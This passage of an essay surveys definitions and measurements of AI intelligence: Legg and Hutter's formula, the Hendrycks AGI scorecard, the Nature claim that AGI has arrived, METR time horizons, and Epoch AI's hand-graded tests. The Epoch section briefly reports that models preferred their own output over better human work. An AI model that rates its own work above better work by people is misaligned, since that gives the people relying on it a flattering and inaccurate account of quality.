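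To express this mathematically, Legg and Hutter imagine a program that acts in an environment and receives an observation and a reward after each action. In a simple environment, the program might guess how many of two coins will land heads and receive a reward if it is right. Chess, a maze and an exam can all take this form. Legg and Hutter consider every environment that a computer could simulate and scale the rewards so that the total in any one never exceeds 1. A program's score in an environment, *V*, is the total reward it can expect there.

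There are infinitely many environments, so a plain average is impossible. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight. The complexity of an environment, *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the weight:

Intelligence = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−*K*) × *V*

The preference for simplicity comes from Occam's razor, the rule of choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Intelligence tests rely on the same rule. When asked what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. A formula with fourth powers also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but 58 would count as a wrong answer on the test.

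Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5.

| Environment | *K* | Weight | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.275 | 0.281 |

The specialist's total is 0.25 × 1 + 0.125 × 0.2 + 0.03125 × 0 = 0.275. The generalist's is 0.15 + 0.1 + 0.03125, or about 0.281. The generalist wins only narrowly, even though its plain average is twice as high (0.8 against 0.4). The specialist comes close because it specialises in the simplest environment. If it scored 0 in A and 1 in C, its total would drop to 0.056. Legg and Hutter use the same reasoning to rank Deep Blue, which could only play chess, below a very basic program that records how well each action has worked and usually repeats the best one.

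*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) identifies two weaknesses, and the example shows both. First, simple environments dominate. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but they barely affect the total. Second, *K* depends on the language the shortest program is written in. If another language described environment A in one bit instead of two, A's weight would be 0.5, and the specialist would win by 0.525 to 0.431. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description. But ten extra bits make a weight about a thousand times smaller, so even a modest change could reverse a ranking.

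Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no program can find *K* for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this and say that they have defined a concept rather than a test. They compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no regularity at all, although mathematicians can only ever test for some regularities.

The definition is useful here because it requires neither a body nor a likeness to people. It also offers an answer to the comparison with libraries. Legg and Hutter discuss a 1921 definition of intelligence as "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed", and ask whether it would make a library intelligent. Under their own definition, a library is not intelligent, because a system has to use its knowledge to achieve something. An LLM does this when it finds and fixes a fault in a large program, unlike a card catalogue.

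### Ten abilities and a percentage

Psychologists already had a definition of general intelligence, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that the debate about AGI has largely ignored it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and tests for it with adapted versions of the tasks psychologists give to people.

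Their framework comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which descends from Spearman's work and arranges mental abilities in a hierarchy. The framework has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as an AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
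| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues call this profile "jagged". GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, which includes learning a procedure and keeping to a user's corrections over time. Newer systems have since overtaken both models, so the totals are of little use for judging the best systems today. The individual scores are more useful as a warning that a machine's high score on one ability is a poor guide to how it will do on others.

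The equal weights are open to question. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new could really count as generally intelligent, however fast it is. With equal weights, a machine could score 90 out of 100 without that ability. But a commenter on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion among philosophers on Daily Nous, compares LLMs to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, who have severe trouble forming new memories. The commenter doesn't think such a condition means a person lacks general intelligence. If that is right, a zero for memory shows a serious disability but may not show whether a system is intelligent.

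*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that Hendrycks and colleagues also had to choose how to adapt the tests and weight the results, because the underlying theory was developed for people. They left unclear whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted. A person who could solve any problem but never started one would still score well on the tests.

### The argument that it has already arrived

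In *Nature* in February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, a scholar of data science and philosophy, informally defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they then rejected the common demands that an intelligent machine be perfect, know everything or outperform all people, because no person has to meet such demands to count as intelligent.

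Chen and colleagues propose three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads and doctoral-level work in several subjects. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which hardly any humans achieve. They held that the best LLMs had reached the first two levels, which is already more than people ask of one another. Since then, LLMs have also proved results that generations of mathematicians had sought, so they have a good claim to the highest level too, at least in mathematics.

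Much of the comment answers objections. The four respond to the complaint that LLMs make things up by saying that people have false memories. They answer the complaint that LLMs have no bodies with the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They also address the complaint that LLMs wait for instructions, arguing that the Oracle of Delphi would still count as intelligent if it gave accurate answers only when people asked.

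Some of these replies are hasty. One reader on Daily Nous objects that Hawking had a body and goals of his own, so he is a poor example of a mind without them. Another, Daniel Story, points out that the four define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. If controlling a body is among the cognitive tasks a human can do, their own definition may require it.

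The philosopher Tim Maudlin goes further and argues that no amount of good output can establish intelligence. Like McCarthy and Shannon in the 1950s, he points out that a big enough table of stored replies could answer as well as a person without being intelligent. He adds that people infer intelligence in others partly because they know others are built like them. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that someone is making convincing imitations.

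The point about fruit is good, because background knowledge should affect what people infer from behaviour. The table is less relevant to LLMs than it looks. A table covering every sequence of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would need about 10^470 entries, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A program that fits in a data centre has to use regularities, such as the rules of arithmetic, to produce replies that nobody stored. Maudlin accepts that the table is impossibly large, but says LLMs show that an unintelligent system can be much smaller. That assumes LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. His argument proves that behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence, but it leaves open whether LLMs have it.

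### Long tasks and office work

If intelligence is what a system can do, measurements of real work should help. The evaluator METR measures how long a task AI can complete, and Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the method. Researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model completes 90% of tasks that take a person one hour, 70% of those that take eight hours and 50% of those that take 27. Its time horizon is 27 hours. For someone who needs an 80% success rate, it would be between one and eight hours.

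The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR had to build longer ones. In November 2026 it reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. They also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people share the results as a sign that AI may soon replace much of office work, although the test is about software.

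The same month, the research group Epoch AI published a less flattering result. It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

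These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of work. It is easy to check whether a program runs, but much harder to check whether a report has found the most important point. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* explains that tasks that are easy to check suit training by trial and error, and warns that progress on other tasks may have been slower. But METR's November report found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the difference may not last.

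Neither result shows whether the models are intelligent. Most people would also fail Epoch's standard on their first day, and nobody would doubt their intelligence. But a new employee learns from corrections and usually meets the standard by the end of the year. A model that repeats the same mistakes every day lacks this ability to learn, which many psychologists would include in intelligence. A more useful test would be whether a model's work at Epoch improves over several months without retraining.

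### Which disagreements are about words?

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought the question was entirely about words. In a 1984 talk he said that whether machines can think is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, which is a fact about English rather than about submarines.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a similar point about the *Nature* comment. It disputes some of the details but objects more to the question itself, and concludes that the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another.

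One can test Dijkstra's view by banning the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains, a method the philosopher David Chalmers recommends. Without the word "intelligent", Floridi and Legg would agree about a good deal. Both could say that LLMs achieve results without working as people do. Much of their disagreement is about whether "intelligence" should name the results or the understanding that produces them in people. Farrell and Chen would still disagree, because they have different expectations of how LLMs will handle new problems.

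| Question | Kind of dispute | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do LLMs do well on problems unlike their training data? | Fact | Tests on new problems |
| Does an LLM's stated confidence match how often it is right? | Fact | Counting its right and wrong answers |
| Must an intelligent system understand, have a body or set its own goals? | Definition | Agreeing on what the definition is for |
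| Should a spam filter and an LLM share a name? | Definition | Deciding who needs the shared name, and why |
| Does the word lead people to trust programs too much? | Consequence | Experiments on people |

Dijkstra was right about the questions of definition, but they can still matter. If a harbour charged a fee for everything that swims, a submarine's owner would care whether submarines count as swimming. Similarly, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on what counted as AGI. In such cases the best definition depends on the purpose. A regulator needs a broad definition that also covers crude programs, while a company that wants to know whether a program can replace an analyst needs a demanding one.

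Disputes about the word's consequences are also factual, but they concern readers and buyers rather than machines. Sinha argues that the language of minds distorts regulation. One example is "hallucination", which suggests that a program normally perceives the truth and has briefly stopped. In fact, it produces true and false statements by the same process, so the term could mislead a judge or a legislator. But experiments so far have found little immediate effect from human-like wording, and the legal definitions of AI don't depend on whether a program has a mind. A critic who wants to replace "intelligence" would need to show that the word does enough harm to justify the trouble.

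The word "intelligence" is hardest to defend when it covers everything that companies and laws call AI. A program that predicts late payments from three numbers isn't intelligent in any sense that Legg, Hendrycks or Chen would recognise. It is reasonable to call the most capable LLMs intelligent if the word means the ability to solve a wide range of difficult problems, but it misleads listeners who think it means that the program understands and cares about things as a person does.
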